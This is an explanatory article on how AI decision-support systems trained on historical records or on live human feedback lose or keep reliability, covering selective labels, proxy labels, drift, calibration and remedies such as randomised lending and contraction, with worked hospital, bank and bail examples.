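# Training AI decision-support systems on historical data or on ongoing human feedback: effects on reliability

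## Two ways a decision-support system can learn

A decision-support system is software whose output informs a person's decision. In a hospital, it may estimate a patient's chance of getting worse overnight, and a nurse decides whether to call a doctor. In a bank, it may estimate an applicant's chance of defaulting, and a loan officer approves or refuses the loan. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) glossary places such "assistive" products on a spectrum that extends to autonomous ones, such as a program that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist. A 2016 US law excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion.

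Many decision-support systems follow rules that experts wrote by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) lists safe prescribing, adherence to guidelines and simple risk scores as the areas of medicine where rule-based systems have had the most effect. Other systems contain a model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer fits to examples. The examples may be historical data, meaning records of past cases that an organisation collected before it started using the system. They may also be human feedback, meaning people's responses to the system's outputs, such as a correction, a right-or-wrong mark, a preference between two answers or an override.

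A system can learn once from old records and stay as it is, or keep learning from its users' feedback. Old records often show what happened in each case, but they become outdated. Feedback is current, but it records a person's opinion of an output, which may be wrong. Which approach stays reliable for longer is mostly an empirical question, and most of the evidence from systems in real use comes from hospitals, with much less from lending, the courts, the military and language models.

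### One case, from input to record

A hospital ward might run a program to predict whether patients will deteriorate. The input for one patient is a set of features, such as his age, pulse, breathing rate and latest blood tests. The program's model uses these to compute an output, say a 32% risk that he will need intensive care within a day. The hospital has set its threshold at 25%, so the program shows an alert.

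A nurse who goes to the bedside may notice that the patient is confused or has just climbed the stairs, which the model cannot know. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish this kind of context from the features a model receives, and give the example of a social worker who considers what callers said about a family. The nurse then decides whether to call a doctor. The outcome, which is whether the patient goes to intensive care, follows some hours later. The hospital stores the features and the outcome, and it may also store the alert, the nurse's action and any feedback she clicked ("useful alert", "false alarm").

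*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) traces the same path for machine-learning decisions in general. It describes a delay before the features and the outcome can join the training data, because the outcome has to occur first. The wait is a day on the ward and may be years for a loan. A click on "false alarm" takes a second, and this speed is a large part of feedback's appeal.

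### Three questions about the training data

The contrast between "old data" and "live feedback" conflates three things that can vary independently: how old the data is, where the labels come from, and how much the system influences the data it later learns from.

The simplest difference between the two is when the data were collected. The system cannot have influenced data collected before its release, though whatever the organisation used previously may have. Data collected after release describe current patients or borrowers and how they are treated now.

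A label is the answer attached to a training case. It can be an outcome (the patient went to intensive care), a past decision (the bank refused the loan) or a person's judgement (a radiologist read the scan as showing pneumonia). Guerdan and colleagues stress that a label usually stands in for something that nobody can observe directly. Developers use the cost of care in place of medical need, re-arrest in place of reoffending, and a supervisor's review in place of job performance. The categories can also overlap. A transfer to intensive care looks like an outcome, but it is also a doctor's decision, which may have depended on whether a bed was free.

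Human judgement counts as feedback only when it responds to something the system produced. If a panel of radiologists labels 10,000 archived scans before release, those labels are historical data because the radiologists were judging the scans, not the system's output. The FDA glossary makes a similar distinction. In ordinary supervised learning, people contribute mainly by labelling data, and the algorithm then trains independently, whereas in human-in-the-loop learning, people interact with the model repeatedly.

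A system can influence its own data in more than one way. A decision can determine which cases enter the data. Pagan and colleagues give the examples of a lender that learns about repayment only from people who received a loan, and a police force that records crime only where it patrols. A decision can also change the outcome itself. If a bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant whom its model rates as risky, the higher rate makes default more likely. If every case enters the data regardless of the decision, and the decision doesn't change the outcome, Pagan and colleagues see no feedback loop of this kind; the model is simply retrained on a longer history of data.

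Guerdan and colleagues ask a related question, whether the outcome a model predicts depends on the decision. The calories in a meal stay the same whatever anyone guesses, but a court can observe re-arrest before trial only among defendants it released. Labels that exist only for the cases an earlier decision let through are called "selective labels", and human judges were producing them long before courts used software. So historical data reflect past decisions, even though the new system has not influenced them.

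The following invented examples show how freely the answers combine.

| Training data | Date | Source of the label | Could the system have shaped the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward records from the five years before the software | Before release | Outcome | No |
| Archived scans with radiologists' readings | Before release | Judgement | No |
| A bank's old approvals and refusals | Before release | Past decision | No |
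| Last winter's temperatures, for a frost-warning program | After release | Outcome | No |
| Last year's ward records, with alerts running | After release | Outcome | Yes |
| Nurses' marks on last year's alerts | After release | Judgement | Yes |

A hospital that retrains its model every January on the previous year's patient outcomes is using new data but no human feedback, because the training data doesn't include anyone's opinion of the alerts. If a nurse marks an alert as a false alarm and the patient collapses three hours later, the case counts as a deterioration when the model is trained on outcomes, but as a mistake to avoid when it is trained on nurses' marks.

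### The range of arrangements

A fixed model, at one end of the range, has parameters that do not change after release. Regulators often call such a model "locked", which the FDA glossary defines as always giving the same output for the same input. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), written from within the FDA, explains that models are usually locked to prevent behaviour that nobody has evaluated. The paper adds that locking does not guarantee steady performance, because the clinic around the model keeps changing.

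Retraining means fitting a new version of the model on data that include cases from after release. It may follow a fixed schedule, but Burgon and colleagues list other triggers: a known change in the inputs, a measured fall in performance, a large amount of new data, or new technology. The model does not change between retrainings, so testers have a definite version to examine.

Online learning removes that interval by changing the model after each case or small batch, without a separate release. According to *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026), such open-ended adaptation breaks the assumptions behind periodic testing, because the model's behaviour keeps changing and the version tested has been replaced by the time testers have their result. The literature uses "adaptive" inconsistently. Burgon and colleagues reserve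 it for models that change in distinct steps, while the FDA's glossary lists "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual learning in general.

*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) proposes a compromise: using clinicians' feedback within limits and reversibly. A separate monitor with its own frozen parameters controls whether to apply an update and whether to undo it. The monitor may not learn from the response that prompted the update.

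A system can also learn by adding to its reference material while the model's parameters stay fixed. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) build such a system, iRAG, in *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support*. iRAG starts with an empty store and adds the input and final decision after every case. When a new case arrives, it retrieves the most similar earlier cases and includes them in the language model's prompt. A setting can reduce the weight of older records by multiplying each record's similarity score by a constant once for every record added since. With a constant of 0.99, a record keeps about 37% of its score after 100 newer ones.

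At first, iRAG hides its answers from the user and only compares them with the user's own. Once the two agree often enough, it shows the user its disagreements and the precedents behind them. If agreement rises further, it decides cases alone and consults the user only when it lacks evidence, at which point it is no longer decision support in the sense used here. Each step depends on how often iRAG agrees with the user's final decision. Mazzoni and Failla say explicitly that agreement is not accuracy, and a system that learned to repeat its user's errors would score well on this measure. They tested iRAG on synthetic customer-support tickets with simulated users, so we don't know how real people would cope with it. In those tests, letting old records fade helped where the right answers had changed and hurt where they had not.

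iRAG also exposes a gap in the word "locked". Its model is fixed, but the same question can draw a different answer next month, because the store has changed. By the FDA's behavioural definition the system as a whole is not locked at all, and a hospital that checked only whether the parameters had changed would miss this.

How often a system learns and what it learns from are separate choices. A developer can retrain every quarter on outcomes or on nurses' feedback, and can fill a data store with either. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review of large general-purpose imaging models, finds that current evidence does not favor any particular trigger, memory mechanism or update regime for continual adaptation in the clinic.

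### Measuring reliability

In a hypothetical example, the ward admits 1,000 patients a month, of whom 100 would deteriorate if no alert were given. The model flags 140 patients, 70 of them correctly.

| | Would deteriorate | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 830 | 860 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 70 of 100 (70%). Specificity is the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged, here 830 of 900 (92.2%). Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 70 of 140 (50%). A nurse on this ward mostly notices the precision, because half of her alerts are for patients who would have been fine, and she gets no alerts for the 30 patients the model missed.

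The table shows how many patients would deteriorate if no alert were given. Once nurses respond to alerts, some of the 70 rightly flagged patients will recover because of the response, and the hospital's records will show fewer than 100 deteriorations. Nobody can therefore fully observe the table's figures while the system is running.

Precision also depends on how common the condition is. If only 50 patients a month were going to deteriorate, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would correctly flag 35 of them and wrongly flag about 74 other patients. Precision would drop from 50% to about 32% even though the model had not changed.

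All three figures depend on where the hospital sets its threshold, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. The AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random true case than to a random other case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The ward's 100 true cases and 900 other cases form 90,000 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.85 would mean the model orders 76,500 of them correctly, if there are no ties.

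A model can rank patients well and still give badly wrong percentages. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. In the FDA glossary's example, if a well-calibrated model predicts a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 in 100 patients with that prediction have it. If the ward's model gave its 140 flagged patients an average risk of 50%, staff should expect 70 of them to deteriorate. If the average were 80%, staff would expect 112, but the AUC could be the same, because halving or stretching every risk doesn't change the order of the patients.

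Systems that change should also be measured for consistency between versions. If the hospital installs an update that also flags 140 patients and gets 70 right, but misses 20 deteriorating patients the old version caught and catches 20 it missed, then sensitivity, specificity and precision stay the same. Yet the new version flags only 50, or 71%, of the 70 patients the old one rightly flagged, so some of what nurses had learned about when to trust the alerts is now wrong. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) cites research on this problem, including 2019 work by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues on the trade-off between a model's performance and its compatibility with the previous version.

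Comparing versions is harder still when the test data change along with the model. Burgon and colleagues give a toy example in which the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 after an update. Perhaps the model improved. Or perhaps the new test cases are easier and the old model would have scored 0.8 on them too. They separate the possibilities by running the old model on the new data:

- learning = new model on new data − old model on new data
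- potential = old model on old data − old model on new data

The observed change in score equals learning minus potential. In the easy-test scenario, learning is 0 and potential is −0.2, so the entire 0.2 gain comes from the data. Another measure, retention, averages the new model's scores on earlier test sets, with more weight on recent ones. It falls when an update makes the model less accurate on older kinds of cases.

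### Two kinds of drift

*What is Model Drift?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defines model drift as the loss of performance that occurs when real-world conditions no longer match the training data. Two kinds of change can cause it.

Data drift is a change over time in the kinds of cases the system receives. For example, the ward may start to admit older patients, but a given set of readings still means the same thing. Concept drift is a change in how the features of a case relate to its outcome. If the ward adopts a better treatment for infection, a fever that used to carry a 30% risk may now carry 10%. In the notation of *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021), data drift, which the paper calls "virtual drift", changes P(x), the distribution of the features x, but not P(y|x), the distribution of the label y given those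 features. Concept drift changes P(y|x).

Real events often cause both data drift and concept drift. Stanford HAI gives the example of a fraud detector from before the pandemic, which might perform poorly afterwards because people shop differently. Online orders became more common, which is data drift. If a large online order from a new customer also became a weaker sign of fraud, that is concept drift. A bank could detect the rise in online orders immediately from the inputs alone, but it would need investigators to establish which of those large orders were fraudulent before it could tell that the warning sign had weakened.

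## Learning from historical records

Systems that will later learn from feedback usually still start with historical data, because nobody can respond to outputs that don't exist yet. Fitting a model to a fixed set of old records is well understood and rarely causes problems. Most problems come from the labels, meaning what was recorded as the right answer and which people have no recorded answer.

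### Training and testing on a fixed dataset

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example builds its deterioration model from five years of ward records. The developers choose a label, such as "moved to intensive care within a day", and collect each past patient's features as they were at the time of prediction. They have to leave out a blood test that a doctor ordered after the patient collapsed, because it would reveal the outcome.

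A computer then searches for the parameters, written θ, that make the model's average loss over the n past cases as small as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ))

Here xᵢ stands for the features of patient i, f(xᵢ; θ) for the risk the model predicts, and yᵢ for the label, which is 1 if the patient went to intensive care and 0 if not. The loss ℓ measures how bad each prediction was. A common choice, the log loss, is −ln(p) for a patient who deteriorated and −ln(1 − p) for one who did not, where p is the predicted risk. A prediction of 32% gives a loss of 1.14 if the patient deteriorates and 0.39 if not. If 100 past patients had identical features and 20 of them deteriorated, the average loss for that group is lowest at a prediction of 20%. This is why minimising the loss tends to produce well-calibrated risks, at least for patients like those in the records.

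Average accuracy gives no extra weight to the mistakes that matter most. Challen and colleagues cite a comparison of dermatologists with a model that classified photographs of skin lesions. Both had difficulty telling benign from malignant moles, but only the dermatologists erred towards calling a mole malignant. That caution lowers a doctor's measured accuracy but protects patients. Challen and colleagues want developers to train models to account for the harms of missed diagnoses and false alarms.

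A flexible model can partly memorise its training cases, so developers hold some cases back and test on those. The simplest way is to pick them at random, say one patient in five. This still needs some care, because a patient may have several recordings. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, used 19,955 heart recordings from 18,909 patients and made sure that no patient appeared in both the training and test data.

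A random hold-out still overstates future accuracy. The held-out patients were on the ward in the same months as the training patients, the same staff treated them, and the same machines took their readings. Anything peculiar to that period helps the model in the test and may be gone by the time of release. Challen and colleagues retell an old story about a US army experiment in which a program learned to tell photographs of armoured vehicles hidden among trees from photographs of empty forest. It did well on one set of images and no better than chance on another, because all the vehicles in the training images had been there on a sunny day and the empty forests on a cloudy one. A random hold-out from the original images would have had the same weather and revealed nothing. (The story circulates in several versions and may be closer to parable than history.)

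Holding out records by date makes the test closer to real use. The hospital can train the model on the first four years and test it on the fifth, so the score reflects any accuracy lost to changes in patients, treatment or equipment between the two periods. The score still overstates future accuracy, though by less. The test year directly follows the training data, whereas the hospital may use the model for years, and fixed models tend to lose accuracy over time. Also, no one was acting on the model's alerts during the test year. If the developers refit the model on all five years after the test, they can use the most recent data, but the version they release is not quite the one they tested.

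Waiting for outcomes widens the gap. A lender who trains a system on completed three-year loans is using data from people who applied at least three years earlier.

After testing, the developers fix the parameters and the alert threshold and release the model. The procedure has real advantages over one in which the data keep arriving. Auditors can examine the dataset before anyone relies on the model: they can count how many patients were over 80, compare a sample of labels with the case notes, or notice that every vehicle is standing in sunshine. A regulator can rerun the test and get the same result, and a hospital can compare two vendors' models on the same patients. Every user also gets the same model, so a fault that one hospital reports is a fault the others can look for. (The same uniformity means that an undetected mistake reaches all of them at once.)

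Repeatability depends on records of how developers prepared the data, and these records are often poor. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reproduces a 2013 analysis of loan applications to a German bank. Its author, who had also worked on the original analysis, had to recover the preparation steps from the old scripts, and three of those steps could not be inferred from the published text.

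### What a model inherits from its labels

A model trained to minimise average loss gets better at predicting the label, whatever the label measures. If the label is a proxy for something else, the model's predictions will reflect the difference between the two.

The best-known example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial program that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the model predicted each patient's health-care costs. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because they have less access to care, so the model gave them lower scores. The program automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and at that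 cut-off Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The model predicted costs as intended. At a given score, Black and White patients went on to have similar costs, so testing the model against held-out costs would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it only because they also had data on patients' illnesses.

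Developers who want to predict reoffending must choose between several imperfect records of it. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* (2025) uses convictions instead of arrests, because an arrest may reflect police suspicion more than anything the person did. As a result, crimes that were never detected or never led to a conviction are not counted. The paper accepts this so that the people labelled as reoffenders almost certainly did reoffend. That seems reasonable. A conviction is a cleaner label than an arrest, but it is still not neutral, because prosecutors and courts also make choices that could differ between groups.

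*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) argues that the common advice to give a model every available feature, and let the fitting discard what doesn't help, can fail when the label is a stand-in for the outcome of interest. Suppose a court cares about crime but uses a model that predicts arrest. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a defendant's address helps to predict arrest even where it has little to do with behaviour. Removing the address would then make the model better at predicting crime but worse at predicting arrest. Because the test score measures only how well the model predicts arrest, a developer who relied on it alone would put the address back in.

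Past decisions are even riskier as labels, because the model learns to imitate the decision-maker. Suppose a bank's ten loan officers all believe that seasonal workers don't repay, and refuse nearly all of them. A model trained on their decisions will advise refusal too. When the bank tests it on held-out decisions, each mistaken refusal that the model repeats counts as a correct answer. If one officer was harsh on Monday mornings and another was lenient after lunch, training averages out these quirks, so the model may be more consistent than any of the ten. But training doesn't average out the belief about seasonal workers, because all ten officers share it.

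Recorded decisions also become outdated, and outcomes alone may not reveal this. Challen and colleagues give the example of a drug that regulators withdraw for safety reasons. Someone can edit a rule-based system the same day. A model trained on years of prescriptions keeps recommending the drug, and there are no records yet of what doctors prescribe instead.

When developers have no usable outcomes or decisions, they may pay people to label old cases. *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023) finds that people label the same item differently when asked a factual question about it than when asked whether it breaks a rule, so a model trained on the factual answers gives different judgements from one trained on the rule-based answers. Experts may also disagree. Challen and colleagues give the example of pneumonia, which doctors define loosely and diagnose inconsistently, so a model has no firm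 ground truth to learn from.

### People whose outcome nobody sees

All of this assumes that every case has a label, even if a bad one. With selective labels, many cases have none. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) takes its main example from bail hearings, where the records show whether defendants missed a court date only if a judge released them. The released defendants are not a random sample of everyone who was arrested. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the difficulty as having to evaluate a system with data from the decision process it is supposed to improve.

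The missing outcomes all come from harsh decisions, such as refusing a loan or bail. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides? How algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* (2025) notes that people can see a lenient mistake when a borrower defaults or a defendant disappears, but nobody can see a harsh one. The article suggests that this may make decision-makers harsher.

A hypothetical bank with 1,000 applicants for identical loans illustrates how this affects a model. The bank's application form records whether each applicant's credit history is long or short. Loan officers also ask applicants with short histories whether they have a permanent job, but don't record the answer.

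| Applicants | Number | Would default | Old decision | Defaults on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 600 | 60 (10%) | All granted | 60 of 600 (10%) |
| Short history, permanent job | 100 | 5 (5%) | All granted | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Short history, no permanent job | 300 | 90 (30%) | All refused | None |

The bank trains a model on its 700 granted loans. In those records, people with short histories default half as often as people with long ones, so the model rates them as safer, with a 5% risk. Their true risk is 95 in 400, or about 24%. The officers had screened the short-history borrowers by asking about their jobs, and the model attributes the effect of that screening to credit history. Holding out some of the 700 loans, either at random or by date, would not reveal the error, because every held-out borrower went through the same screening.

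Real lenders lack repayment outcomes for far more than 300 applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembles 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. The company issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default, and refused the other 337,277 applications. The features of the two groups aren't fully comparable either, because the recorded amount of an issued loan may reflect a reduction by the credit department, while a refused application shows the full sum requested. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research which found that testing credit models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

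Schubert and colleagues found a reversal in emergency medicine similar to the one at the invented bank. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, shows some forms of it clearly and others hardly at all. To see the arteries, doctors must pass a catheter into them, which they do only for selected patients. One hospital's records covered 2,437 emergency visits with a catheter examination and 65,854 without one. The researchers trained three ECG models on the examined patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery. Among examined patients, the models reached AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among unexamined patients, the same scores predicted serious heart events over the next 30 days with AUCs of 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than chance (0.5).

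Their explanation has the same form as the question about jobs. A patient with a normal-looking ECG gets a catheter examination only if something else worries the doctor, such as symptoms or a blood test. So among examined patients, a normal-looking ECG can be associated with disease, and a model that sees only the ECG learns to treat it as a warning sign, which it is not among untested patients.

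The models were judged on catheter results in the tested patients but on heart events in the untested patients, who had no catheter results. The researchers concede that heart events are an imperfect substitute, but a further experiment makes it unlikely that the substitute explains the whole reversal. Using records from a hospital in Chongqing, they trained separate models for different forms of the disease and tried them on the same untested patients with the same outcome. The models for three definitions of heart attack reached AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. The model for unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the ECG, scored 0.310. Among the untested patients, 34.3% of those in the lowest tenth of its scores had a heart event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth.

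In the paper's simulations, the model's ranking reversed only when testing was selective and some cases could not be detected from the inputs. With fully targeted testing, the ranking fell below chance once these undetectable cases made up roughly 35 to 40% of all true cases. A developer can therefore remedy this before collecting any new data by choosing a label that the model's inputs can reveal. The model will then cover fewer cases, because a model trained only on heart attacks that are detectable from its inputs cannot identify the others.

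### Why feedback does not fill the gap

A system that keeps learning after release corrects such errors when they make it too lenient. Suppose the invented bank grants a loan whenever the predicted risk is below 15%, and its officers follow the model. Among the next 1,000 applicants of the same kind, the bank lends to all 400 with short histories, expecting 20 defaults and getting 95. The extra defaults are expensive, but the outcomes go into the records, and after retraining the model correctly puts the group's risk at 24%.

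Now the bank refuses everyone with a short history, including the 100 with permanent jobs, who are its safest customers. Retraining on new borrowers can't reveal this, because none of the 100 will get a loan to repay. A loan officer could mark the refusals as right or wrong, but she never sees the outcome either, so her mark would be an opinion about the applicant. If the model trained on it, the bank would again be using human judgement as a label.

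Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that the damage has no useful upper limit. In their example, every applicant would repay, but 90% have one value of the only feature and 10% have the other. The model has a single parameter, so it can raise one group's score only by lowering the other's. With everyone's outcomes available, the best permitted setting is neutral. If the lender starts with even a slight preference for the small group, it accepts only that group and sees only their repayments, and the next retraining pushes the parameter to the far end of its range. This happens even though the applicants never change their behaviour. The example is deliberately tiny, so it proves that retraining can go this wrong but does not show how often it does.

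The problem is probably most severe in military targeting support. A program might rate the likelihood that a building is a legitimate military target, and an officer decides whether to strike. If the officer decides against it, people may never find out what was inside. If the officer orders the strike, someone still has to establish what was there, perhaps from the air, with much of the evidence destroyed. Developers would therefore have few verified outcomes to train on and would have to rely on analysts' readings of images and intercepts. A high test score would then mean that the program agrees with the analysts, who may never have learned whether they were right. Armed forces publish little about their training data, so outsiders can't tell how far developers have dealt with this problem.

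### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to grant some of the cases that the system or the officer would refuse, and to pick them at random. Suppose the invented bank holds a lottery among the 300 people its officers originally refused and lends to one in ten. Of these 30 borrowers, 9 would be expected to default. The bank then weights each loan by one divided by the probability that it would observe the outcome:

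weight = 1 / P(outcome observed)

The bank gives each officer-approved loan a weight of 1 and each lottery loan a weight of 10, because each lottery loan represents ten refused applicants. The 9 lottery defaults therefore count as 90, and adding the 5 defaults among officer-approved loans gives the correct default rate of 95 in 400.

To learn this, the bank loses money on nine bad loans, less the interest from the 21 people who repay. The estimate is also rough. The number of defaults among 30 such borrowers falls between 7 and 11 only about two thirds of the time, so the estimate for the refused group will often be below 70 or above 110 when the true number is 90. A bigger lottery narrows the range but costs the bank more. The borrowers who default also end up with damaged credit records, from loans the bank had reason to think they couldn't repay.

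Recent work tries to limit this cost. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) limits how far below the usual threshold a lender will go, and how often. For example, a bank with a cut-off score of 650 might lend to one in twenty applicants between 600 and 650 and to nobody below 600. It would learn nothing about people below 600, some of whom may be good borrowers. The paper also considers decisions between approval and refusal, which might include offering a smaller loan. These decisions produce noisier labels, but the paper finds that the labels can still improve later decisions.

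The value of another label falls as labels accumulate, so a lender has most reason to experiment early. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) works out the best policy for balancing the losses incurred while learning against future benefit. In the simplest version, which ignores differences between individuals, the decision-maker accepts people whenever their estimated chance of success exceeds a threshold that rises as more outcomes come in.

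Courts can hardly release defendants they believe are dangerous at random, but judges differ in leniency, and where case assignment is close to random, this difference can partly substitute for random release. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this difference in a method they call contraction. For example, two judges might each hear 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and the strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 fail to appear in court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and remove the 20 whom the model rates as riskiest. They know the outcomes for the remaining 70. If 6 of them failed to appear, the model did better than the strict judge at the same release rate, and the researchers didn't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

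Researchers can use contraction to test a policy stricter than the most lenient judge, but not to learn what would happen to the ten people whom even that judge detained. The method also requires that judge to have heard enough cases.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses the near-random assignment of judges to estimate what a model could contribute to bail decisions. In its simulations, crime falls by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or the number jailed falls by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Judges may care about something the model doesn't predict, such as violent crime in particular, but the paper finds reductions in every category of crime. The study is careful about selective labels, but these large effects are the upper end of what a simulated policy achieves. They also assume that the court follows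 the model's ranking, which real judges are free to ignore.

Without a lottery or a set of varied judges, an analyst can use the recorded features to estimate each case's probability of being observed, then weight the observed cases by the inverse of that probability. This takes little effort, but it often fails. In the invented bank, one in four short-history applicants got a loan, so each of those loans would have a weight of 4. Five defaults in 100 loans then become 20 in 400, and the estimate is still 5%. The weighting can't correct for the missing applicants because nothing in the records distinguishes them from those who got loans. In Schubert and colleagues' simulation, weights based only on the model's inputs also failed to prevent the reversal, while weights based on the true probabilities, which reflected information hidden from the model, restored a useful ranking.

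*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions under which the data yield a single answer. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded features, whether the outcome is observed is unrelated to what the outcome is. The second is that every kind of case had some real chance of being observed. The bank violates the first assumption through its unrecorded question about jobs. Strict and consistent decision-makers violate the second, because a group they always refuse has no chance of being observed, and weighting cannot correct for that. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the experts knew. They propose that where experts nearly always agree on a kind of case, the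 developer should fill in the missing outcome with the one the experts would have predicted. This helps if the experts are right, but if they share a mistaken belief, as the ten loan officers do about seasonal workers, it adds their mistake to the data as fact.

Lenders have long practised a version of this called reject inference, in which they estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. The German bank in *The price of a weak shadow variable* had 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The paper objects that these data do not determine what the correction should correct, so quite different assumptions about the refused applicants could fit the same 4,000 repayment records. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that over repeated retraining such methods can raise accuracy while recall (sensitivity) collapses. This is possible because defaults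 are rare. If 4% of borrowers default, a model that flags nobody is 96% accurate but catches no defaults.

In medicine, a doctor's informed guess about an unseen outcome may be the best information available. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines predictions of neurological recovery. If doctors end treatment, nobody will know whether the patient would have recovered had it continued. The paper therefore tests the model separately on patients with certain and uncertain outcomes. It applies the usual measures to the first group and compares the model with experts' guesses for the second, so readers can see how much of the score depends on opinion.

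Instead of guessing the missing outcomes, researchers can report a range. For the LendingClub data, the records alone place the default rate across all 390,644 applications between 2%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, and 89%, if every one would have defaulted. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, narrow such ranges by assuming a limit on how much selected and unselected cases with the same recorded features can differ. Valdrighi and colleagues apply a similar idea to retraining. They specify an interval for each refused applicant's probability of repayment and train against the worst case within it. They prove a limit on how far the resulting model can be from the one that full information would have produced, and this limit shrinks as the lender refuses fewer people or the intervals get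 narrower. In their lending experiments, the results were close to those of retraining with every outcome known. However, a lender that has never lent to a group has little basis for choosing narrow intervals for its members.

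## How a model that stays fixed loses accuracy

The hypothetical bank's model was wrong about short credit histories when it was released. A fixed model can also start out accurate and become inaccurate as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. The speed of this decline varies widely. Some models keep ranking patients almost as well as before while the percentages they give become very inaccurate.

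### What changes when the parameters do not

The joint distribution of cases and outcomes has two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

On the ward, P(x) describes which kinds of patients arrive, and P(y|x) describes how likely each kind is to deteriorate. A fixed model's expected loss at time t depends on both:

expected loss at time t = Σₓ Pₜ(x) × Σᵧ Pₜ(y|x) × ℓ(y, f(x; θ))

Since θ is fixed, the expected loss can change only if Pₜ(x) or Pₜ(y|x) does. Data drift, a change in Pₜ(x), makes some kinds of patients more common, so the model's errors on them count more toward the expected loss. Concept drift, a change in Pₜ(y|x), alters the right prediction for a given kind of patient.

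Suppose the ward's model gives every patient under 80 a risk of 8%, which is correct, and every older patient a risk of 15%. The older patients' true risk is 28%, but the training data included too few of them for the model to learn this.

| | Under 80 | 80 and over | Predicted to deteriorate | Actually deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 900 patients, true risk 8% | 100 patients, true risk 28% | 87 | 100 |
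| After data drift | 600 patients, true risk 8% | 400 patients, true risk 28% | 108 | 160 |
| After concept drift | 900 patients, true risk 4% | 100 patients, true risk 28% | 87 | 64 |

With data drift, the ward is admitting more of the patients the model was already wrong about, but nobody's risk has changed. A model that had been right about those patients would have predicted all 160 deteriorations. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* describes the same danger, that new cases may fall mostly where the model performs poorly. Its examples of causes include a slow national decline in smoking and the sudden arrival of COVID-19. With concept drift, a better treatment has halved the younger patients' risk, so even a model that had been right about everyone would now be wrong, and more training data from before the new treatment would not have helped.

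Many real changes affect both P(x) and P(y|x). Suppose that only 60 of the ward's 1,000 monthly patients would deteriorate instead of 100, and that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Precision then falls from 50% to about 36%, with 42 correct flags and about 73 wrong ones. Fewer patients have worrying readings, which changes P(x), and a worrying reading is a weaker sign of deterioration than before, which changes P(y|x). The AUC does not change, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would miss the drop in precision.

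This fault is easy to repair once someone has noticed it. The ward's overall odds of deterioration have fallen from 100:900 to 60:940, so staff can multiply the odds in each prediction by 0.57. A predicted risk of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, then becomes 36%. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, recommend this kind of adjustment to the model's intercept (its constant term) when outcome rates change and performance declines.

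### Changes in how people record the data

A model can also fail when nothing about the patients or their care has changed. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, every value becomes about 88 times larger, and the model will then classify healthy kidneys as failing.

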